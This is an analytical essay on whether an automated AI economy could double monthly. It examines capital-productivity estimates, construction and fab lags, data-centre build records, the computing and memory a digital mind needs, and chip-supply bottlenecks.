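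The United States is also at 0.54 in this comparison, although Binder's more detailed tables give 0.61. The international data have only 45 industries, each combining products that need a lot of capital with others that need little. This coarser grouping alone changes the result by about 11%.

This is good evidence that the American figure doesn't result from something peculiar to American industry. It is weaker evidence that the method is right, since any flaw in using money values to represent physical production would affect every country. Binder left out China because he found no reliable data. He expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

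### Production methods for cheap labour

The calculation so far assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots doing what people did. Binder considers this conservative, because firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and had to fit them around human bodies. He has since recalculated the growth rate with methods better suited to an automated economy, using only technology that exists or has existed.

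The simplest change is to remove what industry buys only for its staff. A mining company with no human employees needs no office block, payroll department or canteen, and its trucks need no cabs. If builders also worked as fast as the quickest present-day projects, these savings would raise the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder is more confident in this change than in the others, although he had to guess some of the details. For example, he assumes that vehicles and industrial buildings would cost 10% less if they were not designed for human occupants.

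Equipment would also be less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years will end its life in an economy about a billion times as large as the one that built it, so almost all of its useful work comes too late to matter. It would be better to make cheaper machines that wear out sooner and spend the savings on more of them. A foundation still has to bear its load and a cable still has to carry its current, so durability can only be cut so far, but nobody knows how far. For his more ambitious version, Binder used limits that the AI system Claude suggested without any measurements to support them. These limits have little effect on the total growth rate, which is 1.28 a year with all the changes combined under his more cautious assumption about durability and 1.41 with Claude's limits.

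Those totals also include a shift from machinery to labour. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a person's work for about 8% of the present wage, so a plant could use many more workers and less equipment for each tonne it produces. It is hard to say how much less, because Binder has to extrapolate from studies of how factories respond to small changes in wages to a fall of more than 90%. He warns against taking the resulting numbers too seriously.

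Old factories provide better evidence because they actually ran with more labour and less machinery. Since 1947, American industry has saved labour by installing more machinery, which makes each worker more productive but leaves more capital to reproduce. Binder calculates that the growth rate US industry could sustain with free labour has more than halved since then. An automated economy might therefore grow faster with a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers than with a modern one that employs five and needs much more equipment.

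To measure the gain, Binder identifies 97 industries whose products are comparable across the decades. A computer program selects the best production method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, while robots and computers always come from 2017. The growth rate is 1.12 a year if he allows only the products he can compare most reliably in physical units, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours, and removes the costs of human presence. Adding the less comparable products, better management and shorter-lived equipment raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84. For many of those extra products, he has to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which don't reliably show whether an old machine could do the job of a new one.

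Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower half of the growth-rate range is much better supported than the upper half. The estimate excludes the higher costs of minerals and fuels, which he did not recalculate for the new methods.

### How far the estimates are from monthly doubling

The last column of the table divides the 8.3 a year that monthly doubling requires by each estimate.

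| Estimate | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Speedup needed for monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, taking "a few years" as three | 0.23 | 3 years | 36 times |
| Davidson and Hadshar, about one year | 0.69 | 1 year | 12 times |
| Binder, plants run as now | 0.45 | 18 months | 18 times |
| Binder, emergency utilisation | 0.59 | 14 months | 14 times |
| Binder, all 168 hours | 0.95 | 9 months | 9 times |
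| Binder, methods re-chosen, low end | 1 | 8 months | 8 times |
| Binder, methods re-chosen, high end | 2 | 4 months | 4 times |

All these figures assume that owners reinvest everything, and Binder's also assume that the economy has already shifted towards construction and heavy industry. Even then, the fastest rate is a quarter of what an economy would need to double every month. Binder doubts that existing or past production methods could push the rate much above 2 a year, so monthly doubling would need technology that nobody has yet used.

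The two sets of estimates agree on roughly a year, but they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital. Both sets also use US government figures for the monetary value of that capital.

Measuring in dollars can distort the growth rate because each row of the tables combines many products. If each row contained a single product with a single price, changing the price would leave the growth rate unchanged. Binder also has capital data for only about 70 broad industries, and has to assume that every detailed industry within one of them needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output. A chip fab is therefore treated as needing no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics plant. This may have little effect on the economy-wide average, but it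 could easily hide a bottleneck in one specialised product.

Assuming that recipes stay fixed may also be too optimistic in some respects. Machinery's share of output has to rise sixteenfold, and we cannot tell from the 2017 figures whether machinery makers could expand that much without running short of specialised parts or suitable sites. On the other hand, Binder also leaves out the cost reductions that larger volumes usually bring.

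The assumption of full automation matters more than any of these details. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, but he regards this as a claim about technology, not economics. He also argues that a few remaining human tasks would do little to slow growth at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. He expects AI to have mastered the last tasks by then.

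This assumes that the displaced workers are able and willing to do the remaining jobs. The time available to automate the last tasks also depends on how fast the economy grows. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, which would be more than four years if the economy doubled every year, but only about four months if it doubled every month.

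## Construction time and its effect on growth

A factory adds nothing to output until it is finished. In Binder's figures, delivery and construction delays lower the growth rate by about an eighth if plants run as they do now, and by about a fifth if they run all 168 hours of the week. The assumed delays are the same in both cases, but they lower the growth rate by a larger fraction when the economy is growing faster, and that fraction would be far larger if the economy doubled every month.

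### The lag equation

Suppose that each dollar of working capital yields *a* dollars of new capital a year after upkeep, and that new capital starts work L years after the owners commit resources to it. The capital starting work today then comes from the output of L years ago. If the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(gL). The new capital arriving each year is therefore a × K × e^(−gL), and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

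g = a × e^(−gL), or g × e^(gL) = a

Without a lag, g equals *a*, as in the AK model. The table gives the doubling time in months for several lags.

| Capital productivity per year | No lag | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

A construction lag much shorter than the doubling time slows growth only a little. It adds roughly 0.7 of its own length to the doubling time, so a three-month lag adds about two months to the 8.3-month doubling time in the top row.

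Once the construction lag is as long as the doubling time, it almost entirely determines the growth rate. With a one-year lag, making capital ten times as productive cuts the doubling time from 15 months to five, and another tenfold improvement cuts it only to two and a half. The gains are this small because each new machine still takes a year to build.

For monthly doubling, e^(gL) is 2 raised to the number of months in the lag, so every extra month doubles the capital productivity required. It rises from 8.3 a year with no lag to 17 with a lag of one month, 67 with three months and over 500 with six. With a six-month lag, the economy grows 64-fold between when the steel is committed and when the plant opens. Unfinished projects would make up 63/64 of all capital, and the working capital would have to produce about 44 times its own value every month. For an economy that doubles yearly, a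 six-month lag raises the required productivity only from 0.69 to 0.98 a year.

Investors today lose little by waiting for a factory to be built. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to its cost. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same resources could have grown about fivefold in that time.

### Why the lag is about half the building time

Builders use materials throughout construction, so the average lag between using them and finishing the building is shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes six months to build and builders spend evenly over that period, the average lag is three months. Binder uses this rule to convert building times into effective lags. His main estimates assume an average lag of six months for structures, equivalent to a year of construction, and one month for equipment.

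The rule becomes less accurate as growth speeds up, because the materials bought earliest account for most of the cost of delay. If spending is spread evenly over six months, the rule gives a lag of 3 months. The exact effective lag is 3.1 months if the economy doubles every year and 3.9 months if it doubles every month. With monthly doubling, using the exact lag instead of the rule nearly doubles the capital productivity required, from 67 to about 126.

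Spending can also be concentrated early in construction. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites Census Bureau estimates for very large projects that take more than three years. Builders typically spend about half the money in the first year and 90% by the end of the second. If a three-year project followed this pattern, the average dollar would be spent about 1.9 years before completion, or nearly two-thirds of the building time.

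Data centres may come closer to half, because their most expensive equipment arrives late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Brandsaas and colleagues assume even spending as a compromise between the early cost of the building and the later cost of the equipment.

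### Factories and data centres

An ordinary factory takes one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days in 2019, and Binder regards about six months as current best practice for a large industrial plant. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar doubt a five-month doubling time for robots, partly because builders would have to finish factories within weeks. That is about 50 times as fast as now and would probably need new technology.

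Under the lag equation, an economy could double every five months even if its factories took a year to build, as long as its capital productivity was about 4 instead of the 1.7 it would need with no lag. Builders don't have to finish a factory within one doubling time, because they can start larger projects before the current ones are complete. Still, a productivity of 4 is well above Binder's estimates for existing production methods.

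According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, even though most of the largest sites take longer than that to build. But a self-reproducing economy that grew this way would have to support all its unfinished projects from its own output.

The best-known construction record belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted Musk's claim that the project took 122 days "from start to finish". xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it had been told to expect 24 months, and that it then doubled the site from 100,000 to 200,000 processors in 92 days.

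These are the company's own figures. According to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*, the builders installed the processors in a disused appliance factory, so the 122 days are good evidence of how fast a crew can install computers, cooling and power in an existing building, but not of how fast it can construct the building itself.

The company's next site has a more detailed record, compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the construction of large data centres through satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing, next to an existing building, to the end of February 2025. A first cluster with about 239 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment was running by 19 October, just under eight months later. Capacity reached about 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June, fifteen and a half months after clearing began.

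Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives a shorter time for the first stage. It cites the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, which said the site reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for other large clusters. The figures probably differ because they use different definitions of finished. In early September, Epoch AI could see enough cooling for 200 MW, but several of the gas turbines meant to power the site were not fully connected.

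The whole site also took longer than planned. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for large US data centres to reach a gigawatt of total power, and xAI projected 12 months for Colossus 2. Total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment. By that ratio, Colossus 2 had only about 640 MW after 13 months and passed a gigawatt during the following ten weeks. This is still very fast compared with OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which was due to take about two years to reach 1.2 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

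Two years is also closer to normal for large projects. Among US data centres costing more than $250 million, Brandsaas and colleagues find a median of 18 months from the start of construction to completion, and a mean of 20. The fastest tenth took ten months or less, and the slowest tenth took 35 months or more. Only 48 projects had both start and completion dates, and the records go back to 2003, so the figures may not reflect the recent rush to build.

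SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) suggests that builders have since become faster. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, examined 138 US projects due to open in 2025 and found that the median building time was five months shorter than older planning models assumed. The fastest was a Meta project that put processors in industrial tents before the concrete walls of the permanent buildings had cured. Its first structures went up eight weeks after land clearing began. But Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than those of the rest of the industry.

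### Waiting for plans, power and permission

Epoch AI allows 150 days by default between a finished roof and first operation, for crews to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. The half rule doesn't apply to the shell during this period, because all the money for it has already been spent. A shell that took six months to build would have an effective lag of about eight months, three from construction and five from fitting out.

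Planning takes longer still. For the large data centres studied by Brandsaas and colleagues, an average of 15 months passed between the first plans and the start of construction, and developers abandoned 30% of projects at the planning stage. Commercial buildings in general are similar. *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2024) reports planning times of about a year and a half, with roughly 40% of projects abandoned. *Time-To-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel) reports an average of 17 months, or more than 28 when projects are weighted by cost.

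Not all these months should be added to L. Planning uses hardly any steel or machinery, so a long planning period barely lowers the growth rate if firms know early enough what they will need. That is hard in a fast-growing economy. With monthly doubling, a firm that planned 17 months ahead would be designing plants for an economy about 130,000 times as large as the current one. AI planners would presumably work faster than people, but they would still have to forecast demand over the whole construction period.

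Grid connection can delay a project longer than construction does. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that the wait in the US has risen from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. This wait includes the utility's studies, equipment orders, regulatory approvals and physical work on lines and substations. A data centre that was built in 18 months and then waited the rest of the four years for power would have a very long effective lag, because the whole investment would stand idle during the wait.

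Developers try to avoid this by bringing their own power. According to Epoch AI, the plan at Abilene was to start with gas generators on site and connect to the grid later. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have been done to get approval faster. xAI may also have used turbines elsewhere before it had permits for them. Caplan's objection about regulation therefore has some force, but these builders found ways around the usual wait within a single country, though they still depended on turbine manufacturers.

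### What robot builders could shorten

Binder expects robots working around the clock, with AI organising deliveries, to cut the time needed to build a large plant to between three and six months. A simple calculation gives the same range. In his data, the construction industry works a 40-hour week, so crews that never stopped would work 4.2 times as many hours. If all the work sped up in proportion, a factory that now takes one to two years to build would take about three to six months.

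The saving would be smaller on projects where crews already work nights and weekends. Adding more robots wouldn't always save time, since some tasks have to wait for others. For example, crews can't install a furnace until its foundation is strong enough to bear it.

Prefabrication avoids part of this problem, because a factory can make walls and cooling units while another crew prepares the ground. But the reduction in time on site can overstate the gain. The steel in a prefabricated wall is tied up from the moment the factory cuts it, even if the wall reaches the site only a day before the crew needs it. Prefabrication shortens the effective lag when it lets stages overlap or makes the work faster, not when it simply moves the work elsewhere.

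In his later work, Binder gives each industry its own delays. He assumes that regulatory waiting disappears, that builders match the fastest times anyone has demonstrated, and that starting up a finished plant takes about a third as long as it does now. He also includes the time that goods spend in production and transport. Most manufactured goods take one to three weeks to make today, and he cuts that time to a third as well.

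With these faster times, delays reduce the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.68 a year, ignoring depletion and improved production methods. The doubling time rises from 10–11 months to about 12. In the lag equation, an average lag of roughly 2.6 months across all capital produces the same reduction. Binder's conclusion that construction would not prevent yearly doubling therefore looks sound, provided that automated builders could regularly match the speed that only exceptional projects reach now.

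The same lag would make monthly doubling much harder. The growth rate would have to rise about twelvefold, from 0.68 a year to 8.3. If the lag stayed at 2.6 months, this would require capital productivity to rise more than sixtyfold, from 0.79 to about 50. A twelvefold rise in productivity would be enough only if construction and delivery also became twelve times as fast, which would cut the average lag to less than a week.

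At that speed, processes that extra workers can't speed up begin to matter. Binder allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure and doesn't shorten this in his automated economy. The heat-resistant linings of furnaces also need time to cure, and a chemical plant has to condition its catalysts before it can run normally. Crops and other biological materials take months to grow, and Binder reduces the delays in farming and forestry by only a fifth. Chip factories are also delayed while their operators learn to produce fewer defective chips.

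No single one of these floors rules out monthly doubling. Two weeks of curing would raise the capital productivity required for the concrete concerned by about 40% at monthly doubling, compared with 3% at yearly doubling. Consecutive waits in the same project are a larger problem, since three of a month each would multiply the requirement by eight. Builders could avoid some of the waiting by using steel frames or tents instead of concrete, but blast furnaces would still need linings.

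### Whether to count order backlogs

These estimates leave out the time spent queuing for equipment, which dominates many projects today. CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission construction, reports that key electrical equipment for data centres can take 18 to 36 months to procure. Electrical Contractor reports that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large power transformers. Binder estimates that making a transformer takes only about three months. The rest is a queue, which he excludes, along with the backlogs for ships, aircraft and turbines.

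His reason is that a place in a queue uses no resources. While a customer waits for a transformer, the copper and steel that will go into it are free for other uses. Queues also form because demand has outgrown the industry's capacity. In an economy growing at the von Neumann rate, transformer makers would have enough capacity for each year's orders. Adding today's waiting time to L would treat a temporary shortage as a permanent part of making transformers.

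This is right for the growth rate an economy could eventually sustain, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a transformer now. A transformer is a small part of a data centre's cost, but the building may have no power without one. If everything else is ready, waiting for one leaves billions of dollars' worth of equipment idle. Developers can prevent this by ordering transformers long before they start to build, but they then have to know years in advance what they will need.

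How quickly a backlog clears depends on how fast suppliers can expand. If transformer makers had orders equal to three years of current output, the last customer would wait three years at present capacity, but only about 19 months if output doubled every year. To expand that fast, the manufacturers would need new factories, specialised machinery and electrical steel, and some of these may have backlogs too. Binder's input-output tables are too coarse to rule out these further backlogs.

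## Chips: how many a mind needs and how fast fabs can be added

Advanced chips are a likely bottleneck of the kind that Binder's tables could miss. Every digital worker runs on them, a single company makes most of them, and a new chip factory, or fab, takes years to reach full output. How much this matters depends on how many chips a mind needs, which is far less certain than the cost of a building or the output of a steelworks.

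### Computing power per mind

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Binder takes his central figure from this work. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, giving the most weight to counting the operations needed to model the brain's own mechanisms. Another method scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina. The other two are based on the brain's energy use and its internal communication.

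In "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the number.

Matching a brain's performance is easier than copying a particular brain. An emulation has to preserve one person's memories and habits, and nobody knows how much detail that takes. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap (2008), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, therefore gives separate estimates of the computing power needed at different levels of detail. The coarsest level it estimates treats groups of neurons as single units. The spiking network level includes every neuron and connection in simplified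 form. The electrophysiology level divides each neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks their electrical state, and the metabolome level adds about a hundred chemicals in each compartment.

The table converts these estimates into Binder's eight-processor server, which performs about 30 × 10^15 operations per second and draws 12 kilowatts. It costs $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the data centre.

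| Level of detail | Operations per second | Servers per mind | Cost of servers | Cost with data centre | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 1/3,000 | $92 | $140 | 4 watts |
| Carlsmith, central; groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1/30 | $9,200 | $14,000 | 0.4 kilowatts |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 3.3 | $920,000 | $1.4 million | 40 kilowatts |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 33 | $9.2 million | $14 million | 400 kilowatts |
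| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 330,000 | $92 billion | $140 billion | 4 gigawatts |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 330 million | $92 trillion | $140 trillion | 4,000 gigawatts |

An emulation at the electrophysiology level would need about four times as much computing equipment, measured by power, as Colossus 2 had in June 2026. At the metabolome level, one mind would cost twice as much as all the capital in Erdil and Besiroglu's US-sized economy. The roadmap's levels go down to single molecules, which would take 10^43 operations per second to emulate.

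These conversions probably understate the hardware an emulation needs. The server reaches 30 × 10^15 operations per second only with eight-bit numbers, which suit many AI systems, and it is slower at the more precise arithmetic that a brain simulation may need. Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for a spiking network also seem to imply a higher figure than the 10^18 operations per second they give. If each of 10^15 connections takes ten operations per update and updates a thousand times a second, the total is 10^19.

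They forecast that $1 million would buy enough processing for a spiking network by 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at their recent pace, or by 2042 if ordinary computers set the pace. That much processing costs about $9 million at the price of Binder's server, so the faster forecast has failed, while the slower one may prove too pessimistic. Their faster forecast for electrophysiology is 2033, which would require the price of computing to halve about every five months from now on.

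### When computing stops being a small cost

At Carlsmith's central figure, one server could run 30 minds around the clock. An employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so those 30 minds could do the work of about 130 people. The computing for each job would cost about $3,200, compared with $390,000 of other capital per worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's data.

Computing would therefore make up less than 1% of the capital stock. Its share would rise to about 8% if a mind needed 10^16 operations per second, 45% at 10^17 and nearly 90% at 10^18. The share stops being small between 10^16 and 10^17, which is within Carlsmith's range but below the roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

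Comparing hardware costs with wages gives a similar threshold. At 10^17 operations per second, the hardware for one job costs about $320,000. If it lasts five years, that is about $65,000 a year before electricity, close to the $70,000 Binder assumes for an employee. At 10^18, the yearly hardware cost would be about nine times the wage, and few firms would use such a mind for ordinary work.

Very fast doubling requires much cheaper minds. In an economy that doubles every month, each dollar of capital has to yield about $8.37 a year. US output per worker is about $111,000, so the computing hardware for one job could cost at most $13,000, even if every other machine and building were free. At current hardware prices, a mind could use no more than about 4 × 10^15 operations per second. For yearly doubling, the limit is about 5 × 10^16.

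The limit for monthly doubling is only four times Carlsmith's central estimate and far below the top of his range. If minds need moderately more computing than he thinks most likely, the cost of computing alone would rule out monthly doubling until hardware became cheaper. The limits are somewhat too strict because hardware prices keep falling and the price of a server includes large profits for the chip designer, which are not a physical cost. But chips wear out faster than the 5% a year this calculation assumes, which would lower the limits.

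Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks computing is unlikely to set a hard limit on the number of digital minds. He expects there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But in his median case, most of these minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many people want them. An economy that used minds to build more machines would instead keep buying chips for as long as another worker was worth the cost, so computing could be plentiful in Shiller's scenario but still scarce in Hanson's.

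### Memory

Carlsmith's estimate covers only arithmetic. He assumes the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections, and warns that it also needs these to match a brain.

AI systems can share much of their memory. In one of Shiller's examples, a single model on one cluster of processors generates the conversations of a hundred different virtual friends. Emulations of different people could share much less, because each person's brain connections are different, and even copies of the same person diverge as they learn.

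The roadmap puts the memory needed for a spiking network at 8,000 terabytes. A typical server of the kind Binder prices has about 0.64 terabytes across its processors. The emulation would therefore need 12,500 servers to hold its memory, though 33 would be enough for its arithmetic. The 12,500 servers would cost $3.4 billion, excluding the building, and contain 100,000 processors, as many as xAI first installed at Colossus.

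This estimate may be ten times too high, because Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections and recent simulations use about 10^14. With 10^14 connections, an emulation would need 1,250 servers costing about $340 million, which is still far too expensive for an ordinary worker.

Recent simulations support the view that memory and communication are harder to supply than arithmetic. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24 × 10^15 operations per second, about 1% of the nodes' peak rate. The simulated neurons send signals in small, irregular messages, which averaged 357 bytes. Sent one at a time, these messages would use about 4% of a network link's capacity, so the program has to bundle them.

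Feng and colleagues also saved memory by having the program regenerate connections when it needed them instead of storing them. This works when a fixed rule generates the connections, but an emulation has to store a particular person's connections. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out the same problem in a 2005 simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. That simulation regenerated 10^15 connections on 27 processors and took 50 days to simulate one second.

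An earlier human-scale model, which Feng and colleagues cite, had about half as many connections as theirs and used 14,012 graphics processors, equivalent to about 1,750 of Binder's servers. Simulations with more detailed neurons need even more hardware. One simulation of a mouse's cortex, with 9 million detailed neurons, used 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. A human brain has nearly ten thousand times as many neurons. None of these programs reproduces an individual's mind, but all of them needed far more hardware than the arithmetic alone would require.

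Engineers could design machines with much more memory per processor, as Hanson's expectation of a more efficient kind of computer implies. On present hardware, though, AI systems are much more likely than emulations to be cheap enough for a fast-growing economy.

### From a new fab to a running server

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a chip-production feedback loop in which robots mine the materials, build the fabs and operate them. The new chips run more and better AI systems, which design better robots to build more fabs. The robots would have to expand every step of chipmaking to keep this loop going, and several steps are slow.

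Building the fab takes the longest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, broke ground on its main five-nanometre fab in Taiwan in January 2018 and began volume production there about 27 months later. Its first fab in Japan took 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024. A fab in Arizona took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the last quarter of 2024. These are only three projects, and their technologies differ, but they suggest that location alone can add a year or more.

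A new fab also produces many defective chips at first. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a commentary on the AI industry, gives 12 to 18 months for the engineering that raises the share of working chips to a high level. Some of this work happens before volume production begins, so not all of it adds to the construction time. Binder assumes that automation would cut the start-up period of industrial plants to about a third of its length, which would reduce the 12 to 18 months to four to six.

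The fab also needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. TBPN Digest puts ASML's output at roughly 50 of these machines a year and their price at $350 million each, although that price probably fits the newest model better than the average machine.

For EUV machines, output matters more than price. Suppose chipmakers had 300 in service, which is six years of deliveries at the present rate. To double that fleet in a year, ASML would have to make six times as many machines as it does now. Doubling it in a month would take 72 times the present output, and output would have to double the next month to keep up that pace. The makers of the mirrors and lasers inside each machine would have to expand just as fast.

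Once the fab is running, a wafer for advanced chips spends about 90 days in process. Binder assumes an automated fab could cut this to 30. Wafers spend part of that time waiting between machines, so a fab with more spare capacity could process them faster. But the spare machines would be extra capital that the economy has to reproduce.

Next, a packaging plant joins the processor to its memory. CoWoS, TSMC's main method for AI chips, mounts both on a shared base. *Physical layer*, an anonymous wiki page that compiles trade and press reports, puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 40,000 a year later. The targets were 75,000 to 80,000 for the end of 2025 and at least 135,000 for the end of 2026. These figures imply successive doubling times of about 8, 13 and 15 months.

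Packaging shows that a shortage can ease quickly once a company invests heavily. In early 2024, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company could not meet demand even though it was doubling capacity. But capacity growth slowed as the total increased, even in TSMC's own targets, and packaging plants are much simpler than fabs.

Memory production has proved harder to expand quickly. According to Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook*, AI's demand for advanced memory caused a shortage of ordinary memory, whose price roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025. One popular type cost $250 in October, and Deloitte expected it to reach $700 by March 2026. Some forecasters think the shortage could last a decade. The steep price rise shows that manufacturers could add little supply within a few months, in which time an economy that doubled monthly would double several times.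 It is weaker evidence of how fast manufacturers could grow after several years of heavy investment.

### Wafers in process

If the number of running AI chips doubled every month, chips still in production would greatly outnumber those running. For example, if wafers take three months to process and one million chips are running on 1 January, there must be two million on 1 February, four million on 1 March and eight million on 1 April. Fabs must have started all seven million extra chips by 1 January.

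Wafers started in January become finished chips in April, when the number of chips running has to rise from eight million to 16 million. January's wafers must therefore contain eight million good chips, eight times as many as are running at the start of January. The same ratio holds every month. The table compares this case with a shorter wafer cycle and with yearly doubling.

| Doubling time and wafer cycle | Chips started in a month, per chip running | Chips in process, per chip running |
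|---|---|---|
| One month, three-month cycle | 8 | 7 |
| One month, one-month cycle | 2 | 1 |
| One year, three-month cycle | 0.07 | 0.19 |

If packaging, testing and delivery took another month, the eight would become 16, and defective chips would raise it further. With yearly doubling, the extra month would make hardly any difference.

At one doubling a month, wafer starts would have to grow by a factor of about 134 million in the 27 months TSMC took to build a fab in Taiwan. The lag equation implies that monthly doubling could continue despite such a delay only if new fabs were far more productive than any existing fab.

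### How fast AI computing is growing

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI computing capacity doubled about every seven months from 2023 to 2025. Most of that growth came from higher spending, since the computing power that each dollar bought improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. The growth is therefore weak evidence that chipmakers are already partway to monthly doubling.

The chip industry as a whole has grown much more slowly. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that the market is growing by 11% a year in constant dollars, a doubling time of six to seven years. Most of the industry's revenue growth comes from higher prices, and sales of chipmaking equipment are growing slowly.

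AI computing has grown this fast largely by taking a larger share of the chip industry's output. The memory shortage is one result, since manufacturers gave priority to AI customers and other buyers had to pay more. This source of growth will run out once AI chips take up most of the advanced manufacturing capacity. After that, AI computing can double only as fast as manufacturers add fabs or get more computing out of each wafer.

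The comparison is rough because TechInsights measures money and covers every kind of chip. The most advanced factories may be expanding much faster than the average.

### Would chips limit the whole economy?

In the discussion of Binder's first estimate, one critic doubted that current technology would allow chip production to double every year. The critic had expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and worried mainly that extra spending might not speed up such a complicated industry with such long lead times. Chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they were not at the first. The critic still thought fairly rapid industrial growth was likely.

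Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital that production needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He argued that an economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He conceded that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, but expected that problem to be brief because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

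The amounts support Binder at first. At Carlsmith's central figure, replacing all 180 million workers in the US-sized economy would take about 1.4 million servers. The servers and their data centres would cost about $590 billion, less than three times what the US spent on AI computing in 2025. If the digital workforce then doubled every year, the fourth doubling would require about $4.7 trillion of new computing, 21 times 2025 spending. Spending would reach that level within four years if it kept growing at its recent rate.

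Those sums assume that prices stay the same, which the critic doubts. If manufacturers can't expand production fast enough, extra spending will raise prices instead, as it did for memory. Because chips account for a small share of capital, an economy could afford to build many more fabs than it needs, but that doesn't show that anyone could build them in time.

Binder's reply about lead times is convincing for yearly doubling. An extra delay of two years would multiply the fab capital required by four, which an economy could afford if chips were a small enough part of the total. With monthly doubling, the same delay would multiply it by about 17 million, and even a six-month delay would multiply it by 64. Overbuilding is therefore practical only if the economy doubles fairly slowly or fabs become far quicker to build.

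Another participant suggested that it might be hard to build many more EUV machines, but that manufacturers could make more chips with larger features. A price in Carlsmith's report helps test this. In 2020, an NVIDIA V100, made without EUV, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 operations per second. Ten of them would match his central figure of 10^15 for $100,000, about 11 times the cost of the same performance on Binder's server.

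Spread over a full week of work, those processors would cost about $23,000 per job, or $35,000 if the rest of the data centre adds the same proportion to the cost as it does today. That is less than a tenth of the other capital per worker, so older chips seem a workable alternative for an economy that doubles yearly. However, their cost would exceed the $13,000 limit for monthly doubling, and they would use more electricity per operation. A modern design on the same manufacturing process would probably do better than the V100, so the factor of 11 may be too pessimistic.

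Existing evidence therefore favours Binder on yearly doubling if a mind needs no more than about 10^16 operations per second. The critic has the better case on monthly doubling.

The most useful new evidence would be a measurement of how much computing AI systems use when they do entire jobs without human help, which would replace an estimate based on brains. A result near 10^15 operations per second would leave a large margin for expensive chips. At 10^17, computing would cost about as much as all other capital.

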